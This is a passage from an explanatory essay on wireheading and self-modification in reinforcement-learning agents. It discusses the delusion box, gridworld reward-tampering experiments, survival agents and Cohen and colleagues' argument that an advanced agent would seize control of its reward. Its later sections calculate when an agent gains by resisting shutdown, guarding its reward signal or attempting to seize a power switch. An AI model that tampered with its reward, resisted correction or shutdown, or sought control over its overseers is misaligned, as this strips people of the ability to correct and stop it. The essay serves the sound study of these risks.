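An agent that ignores the change sends A, expecting to send A again and get 10. By the second choice it has the new payoffs and sends B, so it gets −1 by the original ones. An agent that plans for the change knows it will send B the second time whatever it does first, so it begins with B and gets 1.

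The planning agent would give up anything less than 9 of its original payoff to stop the program if it could, since that would raise the outcome from 1 to 10, while the ignoring agent would give up nothing. This indifference makes the ignoring agent easy to correct, but also leaves it open to accidents and to anyone else who wants to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two agents to the designer, who must weigh protection from accidents against the user's freedom to intervene. They add that the choice may already be implicit in the training method. Q-learning, a common algorithm, may naturally produce agents that ignore later changes, while some variants of another algorithm, SARSA, may produce agents that plan for them.

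### Mistakes about oneself

The argument so far assumes that every agent is a perfect maximiser and knows exactly how it is rewriting itself. Yampolskiy doubts that a real agent could come close enough to this ideal for the argument to matter. Gandhi's decision is easy because he knows what the pill does. Somebody who found an unlabelled pill would have to analyse it and predict its effect on his brain, and could not do so perfectly. Yampolskiy argues that a machine that judges changes to its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy, and makes trillions of decisions per second, will make mistakes as soon as it starts running.

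The arithmetic is correct if the errors are independent. The chance of getting 100 such decisions right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and after 500 decisions it is below 1 per cent. But a machine that makes trillions of decisions per second need not consider a new utility function in each one. Some errors would also do little harm, because the agent would only be rejecting a good change. The agent can make fewer risky decisions by keeping its present function whenever it is unsure, as the Gödel machine does when it has no proof, though it would then miss some useful improvements.

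A mistake also need not lead to "return 1". To prefer that rewrite, the realistic chess program would have to believe that the altered player would win more than half its games, when the true figure is 5 per cent. The program is more likely to misjudge changes that look nearly harmless, such as the successor with one weak opening. Such errors would change the goal in many different ways, only a few of which lead to a trivial function. Yampolskiy's objection is therefore a better reason to expect the goal to drift than to expect wireheading. The drift would still be hard to reverse, because after each mistaken change the agent judges by the new function and will defend it.

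Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine how much damage small errors can do. They take the realistic agent and let it fall short of perfection in different ways. If it sometimes chooses actions worth up to ε less than the best, self-modification can make matters much worse over time. A loss of δ that begins at step t is worth only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, because of discounting. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε today may therefore allow a later loss of up to

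ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

with a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), the most there is to lose.

With γ = 0.9, the maximum value is 10, and a tolerance of 0.01 is a thousandth of that. The chess program will not install "return 1" now, because it would lose 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. But the same loss 58 steps ahead is worth 4.5 × 0.9⁵⁸ today, just under 0.01, so the program could accept a successor that will make the rewrite then. By step 67 the limit on the loss has reached the full 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.99 and the same relative tolerance, the limit reaches the maximum at about step 690. A perfect maximiser would not accept such a successor, because it rejects any loss, however remote.

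These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will perform this badly. An agent that kept checking its choices to within 0.01 until the rewrite came due would refuse it. The decline happens only if the agent has by then adopted a policy that checks less carefully.

Errors in knowledge are less harmful. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 in value. If its predicted probabilities are off by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. These limits don't grow with time, and they are no higher for an agent that can rewrite itself, because it still makes only the changes that look best according to its nearly correct knowledge.

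This may not answer Yampolskiy, because his agent makes a different kind of prediction error. In the model, the agent can be wrong about how the world responds to its actions, but it always knows which policy it is installing, so nothing corresponds to the unlabelled pill. If it misjudges where a known policy will lead, that looks more like an error of choice, which can compound. Tětek and colleagues also assume that every error is small, whereas Yampolskiy has in mind an agent that is usually right and occasionally very wrong. They say that errors of varying size would need a significantly different analysis, though they suspect that in many realistic models the loss would depend similarly on time and the size of the errors.

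### Goals that others can see

A realistic agent with no defects may still have good reason to change its goal if somebody else is watching. Omohundro's talk lists three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent's utility might depend on what its own stored function looks like, or the function might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts would be worthwhile. Omohundro finds the third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, the most interesting. An agent might make itself want revenge even when taking it would leave the agent worse off, then show this change to its opponents to deter them.

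Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an agent should change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its current one better. This will usually require that the agent cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function. Keeping its goal and copying the behaviour of its altered self would not always work as well, because sometimes the change itself produces the benefit. For example, a villain with a brain scanner might threaten to shoot anyone who fails to adopt a new goal.

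Promises are a less exotic example. Suppose a machine gains 10 units of utility if Alice cooperates, and promises her a reward that would lower its utility by 3. Once she has cooperated, giving her the reward only loses the machine 3 units, so Alice expects it to break its promise and doesn't cooperate. If the machine visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise loses it 5 units, Alice can rely on getting the reward. The machine then ends up with 7 units by its original function instead of 0.

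Other changes of this kind can backfire. An agent that would rather get nothing than accept less than 80 dollars of a shared 100 will do well against an ordinary negotiator, who would take 20 over nothing, but two such agents facing each other will both get nothing. An agent that makes itself unable to give in to blackmail has to define blackmail so that it can still make ordinary trades, such as paying a barista for coffee.

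Theorem 16 does not cover these agents, because it assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does in it. When others can read the utility function and react to it, rewriting it affects the world directly. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues make the corresponding condition explicit by requiring the reward function to be private to the agent, which may otherwise change it to convince others that it will cooperate. They also require that the function carry no information about the world, since an agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

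A series of strategic changes can leave an agent with a goal far from its original one. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. The two form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that values both objects equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because the extra thumbtacks will outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Each change was an improvement according to the utility function the agent had at the time, but the original paperclip maker now works against paperclips. It could have protected itself by accepting the alliance only with a rule against later changes that its original function would reject. Miller and colleagues add that allies may also distrust a partner that could easily rewrite its new goal.

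Most of these bargains lead away from "return 1", because allies and customers want something from the agent, and a machine that is satisfied with everything has little to offer them. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would take on a modified goal if that preserved part of the old one. Under intense competition, Miller and colleagues expect machines to converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to surviving among rivals, which would keep them active. An enemy that wanted the agent harmless might demand a trivial goal, but a realistic agent would agree only if refusing would harm its present goal even more.

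Miller and colleagues do not count ordinary wireheading as a strategic change. If a machine turns out to prefer raising an internal measure of progress to making progress, they conclude that its goal was always to raise that measure and that its designers were mistaken about it. This conclusion could also apply to the original chess program, even with the realistic formula, because its utility is the latest reward it receives. The program would refuse to install "return 1", but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 16 does not stop it from altering the chessboard program to send a reward of 1 for lost games.

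## Agents that can alter their own reward signal

The chess program has no reason to refuse a forged reward, because its original utility function assigns the same utility to a forged 1 as to an earned 1. Even if the program has accurate information that it is losing every game and that it arranged the false reward itself, its utility is no lower, because the function takes only the reward as input. Any utility function that depends only on the agent's observations has the same weakness. It assigns the same utility to two situations that produce the same observations, even if the agent has finished its task in one and abandoned it in the other.

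### The delusion box

In 2011 the inventors of the Simpleton Gambit turned this problem into a model. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divide the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where its work takes place, and a delusion box, which stands between that environment and the agent. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent sends out an action with two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program, d, for the box.
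2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action and emits an observation, oᵉ.
3. The box runs the agent's program on that observation.
4. The agent receives the result, o = d(oᵉ), and its utility function reads only this.

At first the box passes every observation on unchanged. If the chess program loses a game, it receives the final position and a reward of 0. If it has reprogrammed the box to replace every reward with 1, a loss gives it the same final position but a reward of 1. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so the change does not affect the game.

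The box stands for anything that gives an agent control of its own inputs, such as a way to reprogram the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau think a capable agent would probably find such a method because it will have much control over its immediate surroundings. They add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent this, since the box is useful according to the machine's present utility function.

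### Four agents and what they want

Ring and Orseau give the delusion box to four agents, all modelled on AIXI, an idealised learner. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future utility.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the moment its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | Yes |
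| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly; otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the more possible environments its observations have ruled out | Not consistently |

The answers in the last column are the paper's Statements 1 to 4. Ring and Orseau support them with "arguments" and avoid the words "theorem" and "proof" because the reasoning is less rigorous than those words suggest.

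The simplest case is the reward-maximising agent, which sets its reward to 1 and leaves the rest of each observation alone. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and still receives accurate information about the world. It can therefore see threats coming, and Ring and Orseau argue that it will behave much like a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its own program running unchanged.

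The goal-seeking agent uses the box because faking an observation is usually quicker than achieving the goal. For example, a delivery robot's goal might be to see its parcel on the right doorstep. The doorstep is 20 steps away, but the box can produce an image of the delivered parcel in one step. The agent's utility halves with each step of delay, so it values real delivery at 2⁻²⁰ and the fake at P × 2⁻¹, where P is the probability it assigns to the box existing. It therefore prefers the fake whenever P is above 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in 500,000.

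The threshold is so low mainly because the agent discounts future reward so steeply. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of the halving, the robot would cheat only if P were above 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. If faking took as many steps as delivering, the robot would have no reason to cheat even if it were certain about the box. A designer could in principle gain some protection by making the goal depend on a long series of observations, although the agent would then only have to fake a longer series.

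Like the animal in the dark room, the prediction-seeking agent can make its observations easy to predict, but it doesn't have to stay in one place to do so. It starts with a probability for every environment it might be in, and each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the total probability that remains. If it gave the true environment an initial probability of one in a million, it would need about 20 errors to identify it. However, it only needs to learn that its environment contains a box. If all the environments with a box had a combined probability of one in eight, about three errors would be enough. The agent could then set the box to send the same observation forever and never make another mistake.

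The reward-maximising agent only has to replace its reward, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also have to replace their observations. They therefore blind themselves to their environment, which Ring and Orseau consider closer to what drugs do to people.

### How confident the agent has to be

An agent that is unsure whether a box exists risks giving up honest reward for nothing. Ring and Orseau calculate how sure the reward-maximising agent has to be before it takes that risk. Let P again be the probability it gives to the box, and let r be the average reward per step it expects from honest work in a world that has a box. If an attempt to use a box that isn't there earns nothing, then using the box is worth at least

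P × 1.

Honest work is worth r if the box exists. If it doesn't, honest work might pay anything up to the maximum of 1, so leaving the box alone is worth at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent will certainly use the box once the lower limit for using it exceeds the upper limit for leaving it alone. This happens when P > 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

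| Expected honest reward, r | Probability of a box above which the agent uses it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

The more reward an agent earns by doing its task, the more confident it must be that the box exists before it will use it. A chess program that wins half its games will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that there is one. For a program that wins every game, the threshold is 1, so it has nothing to gain by using the box, just as it would gain nothing by installing "return 1".

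However, these figures are upper limits. Ring and Orseau say that the agent will use the box "no later than" the point where P passes the threshold, and they assume, in favour of honest work, that it would pay the full 1 in a world without a box. If work pays r in either case, the agent should use the box as soon as P exceeds r. For a program that wins half its games, this lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5. If the agent could try the box while working normally, and so lose nothing if the attempt failed, any probability above 0 would be enough.

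An agent that is unsure what determines its reward could also find out by experiment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent with two possible models of its reward. In one, the reward is whatever number somebody enters at a certain keyboard. In the other, more benign model, wireheading would earn little because it would not satisfy the operators. According to the paper, an ordinary Bayesian agent, which weights each model by its probability, would benefit from trying to wirehead to see which model is right.

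A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and earns 0.9 per step honestly, for a total of 90. It can spend one step testing for a box. If the test succeeds, it gets 1 at every step, or 100 in all. If the test fails, it earns nothing on that step and goes back to work, ending with 99 × 0.9 = 89.1. The test is worthwhile if

100P + 89.1(1 − P) > 90,

which is true once P exceeds about 8 per cent, far below the 91 per cent in the table. With 1,000 steps left, the figure falls below 1 per cent. Good pay still makes a difference, since an agent with 100 steps left that earned only 0.5 per step would run the test at a probability of about 1 per cent. But a patient agent has so long to enjoy a successful result that even a remote possibility is worth checking.

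*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proposes an agent that judges each action by the worst result predicted by any model it considers plausible. Such an agent would assign wireheading no more value than it has under the benign model, so it would have little reason to run the test. This works only if the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the benign model among those it considers.

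### An agent that wants only information

Like the prediction-seeking agent, the knowledge-seeking agent starts with a probability for every environment it might be in. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total probability of the environments that the history h has not ruled out. It therefore seeks observations that rule out as many environments as possible, so that ρ(h) is as small as possible at some distant time.

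The box doesn't help the agent find out which environment it is in. If the agent tells the box to send only zeros, it will see zeros in every environment that contains a box, so seeing them rules none of these environments out. To learn which one it is in, the agent has to look at what the inner environment really does.

Statement 4 is weaker than this explanation may suggest. It concerns a version of the agent that already knows how its environment will respond, and Ring and Orseau only expect a learning version to behave similarly. They also say the agent will not use the box "consistently", so it may still use it sometimes. An agent that had never tried the box could presumably learn something from a first attempt.

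Orseau later gave a simpler explanation in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). He says that an agent can easily fake a reward but can't fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. He suspects that seeking knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

Orseau also concedes that the 2011 agent has a serious fault. It works only in deterministic worlds, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In a world with randomness, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television for ever, which Orseau says one could well regard as self-delusion. If the delusion box could generate truly random numbers, this agent might have as much trouble leaving it as the reward-maximising agent does.

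The fault comes from rewarding surprise. If a television shows one of 256 equally likely patterns at each step, every pattern carries 8 bits of surprise, however long the agent has been watching. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls an agent that pursues this quantity entropy-seeking, and contrasts it with an information-seeking agent, which values only changes in its beliefs:

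information gained = uncertainty before the observation − uncertainty after it.

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, again in bits. An agent that considers two theories equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty, and it gains 1 bit from an observation that settles which is true. If both theories predict random patterns on the television, no pattern favours either theory, so the agent gains no information by watching. In a deterministic world the two kinds of agent have the same preferences, because any observation that surprises them also tells them something they didn't know.

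Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, show that the information-seeking version does not treat noise as information and avoids inescapable traps. Aslanides (2016) implemented several of these theoretical agents as a web demonstration for a master's thesis, *AIXIJS*, and confirmed the difference in a small maze. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched a nearby source of noise, while the information-seeking agent explored the maze normally.

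The main drawback of a knowledge-seeking agent is that nobody can assign it tasks. If its owner wants a clean kitchen, the agent will study the kitchen but clean it only if cleaning is informative. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, presents this independence as an advantage, since the agent needs no teacher to define its tasks through rewards.

An entropy-seeking agent can do useful work by coincidence. In one of Aslanides's mazes, the only source of both reward and noise was a dispenser that gave out rewards at random. The entropy-seeking agents gathered around it and collected more reward than an agent that was trying to maximise reward. They did well only because the noise and the reward came from the same place. Aslanides couldn't explain why the reward-maximising agent did so badly, and considered a bug in his planning software possible but implausible.

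Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence, since only it behaves as its designers intended. This is a weak recommendation, because the designers intended it only to learn. Its utility function gives it no reason to prefer watching a thing to taking it apart, and the result about traps protects the agent's ability to keep learning, not anyone else's safety.

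An information-seeking agent can also run out of things to learn. If its only uncertainty is which of 100 equally likely squares hides a dispenser, it has about 6.6 bits to gain in total. Once it has them, every action is worth 0, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. Aslanides points out that this can't fully happen in a rich enough world, because some theories make the same predictions until a date that hasn't arrived. For example, the agent can't yet distinguish the theory that emeralds will stay green from the theory that they will turn blue after next Tuesday.

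### The blue tile

Aslanides also tested an agent that could alter its own reward signal. He put it in a grid with walls and a reward dispenser that it had to find. Stepping on a blue tile replaced every later reward with the largest whole number that JavaScript, the demonstration's programming language, can safely handle, which is about 10¹⁶. The dispenser's ordinary reward was 100.

The agent planned only six steps ahead, so at first it searched for the dispenser as it would have in any other maze. When the blue tile came within six steps, it stopped searching and went straight there. After that, Aslanides writes, it had no incentive to do anything useful because "every action is bliss", meaning that all its options now had the same enormous value.

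The demonstration makes the agent's decision much easier than in Ring and Orseau's model, where a forged reward can be no higher than the best honest one. If the tile had paid 100 per step, it would have been only a third better than a dispenser that paid out three times in four, like the one in Aslanides's standard maze. The honest reward would then be 0.75 of the maximum, and by the threshold formula the agent would need to be 80 per cent sure that the tile worked before choosing it. With a reward of 10¹⁶, almost any probability that the tile worked would be enough.

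### Six ways to tamper

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended the demonstration to other links between the world and the score. They distinguish six things that an agent might alter. A cleaning robot that gets more reward for a tidier room can illustrate all of them:

| What the robot alters | How it might do so | Did Majha and colleagues simulate it? |
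|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrites the number stored in its memory | Yes |
| Reward function | Rewrites the scoring rule so that every room earns the maximum | Yes |
| Observation signal | Replaces its camera images with pictures of a tidy room | Yes |
| Observation function | Changes its vision software so that every room looks tidy | Yes |
| Belief | Edits its stored belief about the room to "tidy" | No |
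| Rule for updating beliefs | Treats everything it sees as evidence of tidiness | No |

Whether an agent benefits from altering its reward signal depends on what determines the reward. If a cleaning robot's reward depends directly on the state of the room, false pictures of a tidy room gain it nothing. If the reward depends on what the robot sees, those pictures earn as much as a tidy room does, and a robot penalized for visible dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. Hibbard proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world, but *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that some utility functions of this kind still favour self-delusion. Majha and colleagues suggest that an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs may have an incentive to edit them. They leave open whether an agent that updated its beliefs by the exact laws of probability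 could do so.

Majha and colleagues tested Aslanides's original tile and three new ones in grids from 7 to 20 squares wide. One new tile changed the reward function so that every square earned the maximum. Another replaced all the agent's observations, so that it appeared to be surrounded by gold wherever it went, and the third changed the observation function with much the same effect. The agents sought out each kind of tile, as the theory predicted. They even accepted the change to the reward function, though an agent using current-reward-function optimisation would have gained nothing from it.

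Some agents missed the chance to wirehead because they had limited computing power. They planned by simulating a sample of possible futures, and the number of possible futures grows very quickly with each additional step. An agent that can move in four directions or stand still has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences of six actions, but the standard setting in Aslanides's thesis allowed only 600 samples. When Majha and colleagues let the agents plan far enough ahead, the agents consistently wireheaded.

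This suggests that some agents behave honestly only because they haven't noticed the alternative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts something similar for much more capable systems. A simple agent may only associate high reward with doing what people want, but one that understands the world better may see that it could change the reward stored in the computer.

The gridworld experiments support this prediction only to a limited extent. The agents knew the maze's layout from the start, except for the dispenser's location, so they didn't have to discover that tampering was possible. In the threshold calculation, this means P was already close to 1. The experiments therefore show that a good enough planner will take a shortcut it knows about, but not how readily a learning system would find one. Evidence from less artificial settings was slow to appear, and Africa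 and Ting describe the closest earlier experiments as studies of reward hacking.

Majha and colleagues also offer a formal test for wireheading. They compare an agent that can affect its own inputs and internal parts with one that can affect only the outside world. If the first ability changes which policies the agent may follow, they call the agent wirehead-vulnerable. If the two sets of policies do not overlap, the agent always wireheads, and they call it strongly wirehead-vulnerable. They know of no reliable way to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

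The test looks at behaviour, so it applies to agents of any design. But they acknowledge that it may also rule out changes that a designer would welcome. A robot that improves its vision software to find more dirt is altering its observation function, and so is a robot that changes the software to make every room look tidy.

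## What an agent does once its score is at the maximum

Once Aslanides's agent had stepped on the blue tile, nothing in the maze could take its reward away. A real machine that had seized control of its score could still lose its reward, because its owners could repair the signal or shut the machine down. Some writers on AI expect such a machine to sit idle, since its score can't go any higher, and others expect it to fight to keep the score where it is.

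### The Lebowski theorem

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked on Twitter that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the contented idler in the film *The Big Lebowski*. A blog post about the tweet, *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, presents it as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. According to the post, this would be extremely hard work, so a clever enough machine would make itself stop caring about paperclips and idle instead.

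The post also quotes a much older version of the joke, from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. According to a textbook in the novel, a dim machine does what people tell it, while a smart one first works out whether doing the task or avoiding it would be easier. Some of Lem's computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone.

In the serious version of the argument, a machine able to kill everyone on the way to making paperclips could presumably get the same score by feeding its cameras false pictures, bribing a programmer or overwriting a counter. Each of these takes fewer steps and is less likely to fail, so the machine should prefer it. In a looser version, the designers have blocked the obvious ways of cheating, and the machine would look for the easiest result that still satisfies its goal. A paperclip maker might stop working because it concludes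 that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips.

The argument assumes that the machine values the score itself. A realistic agent, which judges the future by its present utility function, would refuse to install "return 1" however easy that was. Even for a machine that does value its score, the argument only explains how it would reach the maximum, which is by cheating if that is easier than making paperclips. It doesn't predict what the machine will do if somebody later tries to undo the cheat.

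### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau took up this question in the second half of their 2011 paper. In the first half, their agents are immortal and risk nothing by using the delusion box, the device that rewrites their observations. In the second half, the agent's program is stored in the world, which can read and overwrite it. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action, a program for the box and the next version of itself, but the world determines which version runs.

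Ring and Orseau define a survival agent for this setting. Its utility is 1 at every step at which its program is still the original one, and 0 otherwise. They then compare it with an agent that maximises reward, under two simplifying conditions:

1. The world can replace the agent's program with only one other, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report nothing but zeros.
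2. The agent can falsify its reward without losing any other information about the world.

Under these conditions, the reward is 1 exactly when the program is intact, because an optimal agent always uses the box to set its reward to 1 and the simpleton always receives 0. The reward-maximising agent and the survival agent therefore assign the same utility to every step. If both look 100 steps ahead and the world replaces their programs after 60, each gets a total utility of 60. Ring and Orseau's Statement 6 is that the optimal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. "Optimal" here means that the agent already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn this to end up behaving the same way.

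They also believe that the result holds more generally, "under reasonable circumstances". However, the result depends mostly on the first condition. Suppose the replacement program also kept the reward at 1, or the reward wire stuck at 1 after the original program had gone. If the agent counted that future reward as its own, it would lose nothing by being replaced and would no longer behave like a survival agent.

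An agent whose goal is to survive may also end up doing little. According to Statement 5, a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. In Ring and Orseau's example, action 1 is harmless, but action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this sufficiently likely, it never tries action 0 again, so it would not discover if the action later became safe. An observer might think the agent was idle because it kept repeating one harmless action, but it would still resist being switched off.

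Staying safe is harder for the other agents with a delusion box. The prediction-seeking agent can't see threats coming while it uses the box, but if it observes the world to protect itself, it will make prediction errors. An agent with a goal that it can reach only once might first find a safe place in which to fake its success. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could do so by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

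### The number on the box

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine could control its own reward for the rest of its life if it took over the world and neutralised everyone able to interfere. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) sets out assumptions under which an advanced agent would try to do this.

Cohen explains their main thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to an agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers can measure what they want. But the agent starts without a model of the world and has to learn from experience what makes the number go up.

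Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may be the number on the box, or it may be the number that reaches the camera. The agent could test this by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If its reward jumps to 1, the number on the box does not determine the reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation could refute the second explanation, on which the reward itself is the goal. The agent learns about its goal only from rewards that somebody has sent, so it never sees evidence that could separate the reward from what the reward was meant to represent.

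Once the agent's score is at the maximum, anyone who might take the card away is a threat. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving us none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that humanity probably would not survive if such an agent were deployed.

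The argument has six assumptions, and there is something to say against each:

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does | It may never ask where its reward comes from, because training has given it other aims |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally | A very cautious agent may leave some hypotheses untested |
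| It has no strong initial bias towards the explanation its designers intended | To an agent that has seen only chessboards, "reward comes from winning" may be far simpler than a theory about a computer that simulates chess |
| Testing the two explanations costs it little | For an agent that looks only a few steps ahead, even a short test takes up much of the future it cares about |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough ways of acting can probably manage it | Its designers may have given it too few ways of acting |
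| An advanced enough agent will beat a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible | The agent may never become that advanced, or people may start with too great an advantage |

The objection to the first assumption has attracted the most argument. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing its task over finishing its task without reward. The essay argues that training an agent with rewards does not reliably make it one. A possible reply is that some tasks leave an agent little choice. To do well over 50 plays of an unfamiliar video game, it must use the score to work out what counts as success, and then pursue that.

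But an agent can use a score as evidence without preferring it to everything else. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than meditation and still refuse it because of what it would do to his aims. The reply is strongest for an agent whose only source of goals is its reward.

The assumptions about hypotheses and tests explain why the agent would take control of its reward, but not how far it would go to keep that control, which depends on how much it stands to lose.

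### When every outcome scores the same

Suppose the chess program's new function returns 1 for every history, including those in which somebody has switched the program off. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, every course of action is then worth 100, whether the program resists shutdown, cooperates with it, or plays chess badly.

The program's behaviour now depends on how it breaks ties. Ring and Orseau's agents break them lexicographically, taking whichever tied action comes first in a fixed order. With this rule, the program would always choose the first available move, and if "shut down" came first in the list, it would shut down. A program that chose at random between doing nothing and the 20 legal opening moves in chess would choose to do nothing in less than 5 per cent of cases. A trained system might carry on as before, since nothing would push it to change.

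Inaction is only one possibility, and it requires either that doing nothing is the default or that acting carries a small penalty. Another is random behaviour, which isn't necessarily safe. A program that operates a crane at random could do far more harm than a chess program that chooses its moves at random.

If the history ends when somebody switches the program off, the function has nothing left to score, so being off is worth 0, like death in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Staying on is still worth 100, so the program has a strong reason to prevent the switch-off. The same command, "return 1", gives it no such reason if the history continues after the program is off.

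Whether a program resists shutdown also depends on the range of its rewards. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, a program that held its reward at the maximum would get no more by staying on than by being off, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown. It would still have a reason to resist repair, since repairing the signal could bring back negative rewards.

Everitt and colleagues leave open which of these programs "return 1" would produce. Their model could not have settled this, because only the agent can change its utility function in it, so nobody else can change it back. They warn that a program that tries to survive could be hard to stop, and compare it to a computer virus, which they describe as a very simple survival agent.

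### What control of the signal is worth

Now take an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step while it is running and controls the signal. At each step there is a chance p that it loses control for good, after which it gets nothing. Its value V consists of the reward it gets now and, if it keeps control, the same prospects one step later:

V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V

which gives

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

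A risk of losing control therefore works like heavier discounting. The table gives the agent's value for several discount factors. The last column shows the largest share of its reward the agent would give up at every step to cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

| γ | Value at p = 1% | Value at p = 0.1% | Value at p = 0 | Share it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.980 | 1.998 | 2 | 0.9% |
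| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 10 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 500 | 1,000 | 82% |

An agent with γ = 0.99 nearly doubles its value by making itself safer, while one with γ = 0.5 gains less than 1 per cent. If the agent with γ = 0.5 were certain to keep control, it would get half its value from the first step and 99.9 per cent from the first ten, so a danger that will probably take 100 steps to arrive matters little to it.

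The same figures determine how big a gamble the agent would take. Suppose an attempt to seize the power switch would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent if it succeeded but end the agent at once if it failed. With γ = 0.99, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 50.3/91.0, or about 55 per cent. With γ = 0.5 the agent would need 99 per cent, and with γ = 0.999 only 18 per cent. A patient agent with a poor chance of winning would do better to keep quiet and cooperate, which is why Cohen and colleagues need to assume that an advanced agent will beat weaker opponents.

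The agent may also still receive some reward after losing control. If its owners would repair the signal and put it back to work at a reward of 0.5 per step, then with γ = 0.99 its discounted future reward would still be 50. Cutting the risk of losing control from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would then raise its expected discounted reward from about 75 to about 95. This gain of 20 is half of what it would be if the alternative were permanent shutdown.

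### When an agent would stop guarding its score

A short horizon alone does not make an agent idle. At γ = 0.5, guarding the signal still raises the agent's value from 1.980 to 1.998, and a strict maximiser will take any gain that doesn't reduce its reward. If guarding reduces the reward by 0.01 per step, the value of guarding falls to 1.978, so the agent does better to do nothing. At γ = 0.99, the same reduction leaves the value of guarding at about 90, compared with 50 for doing nothing, so the agent keeps guarding.

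A patient agent will also stop reducing risk once the effort outweighs the gain. With γ = 0.99, cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent is worth about 41. Cutting it again to 0.01 per cent is worth another 8, and removing it entirely is worth only 1 more. If the effort for each improvement were equivalent to a loss of 5, the agent would make the first two and then stop. The scenario in which a machine takes all the energy on Earth to remove the last trace of risk therefore requires a machine that loses practically nothing by using effort and resources.

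An agent that controls its reward signal may escape the penalties its designers built into that signal. For example, designers who want an agent to save electricity would normally reduce its reward when it uses electricity. An agent that holds its reward at 1 has overwritten that penalty along with everything else in the signal. Only drawbacks outside the signal would still restrain it, such as the chance that a bold plan gets it caught.

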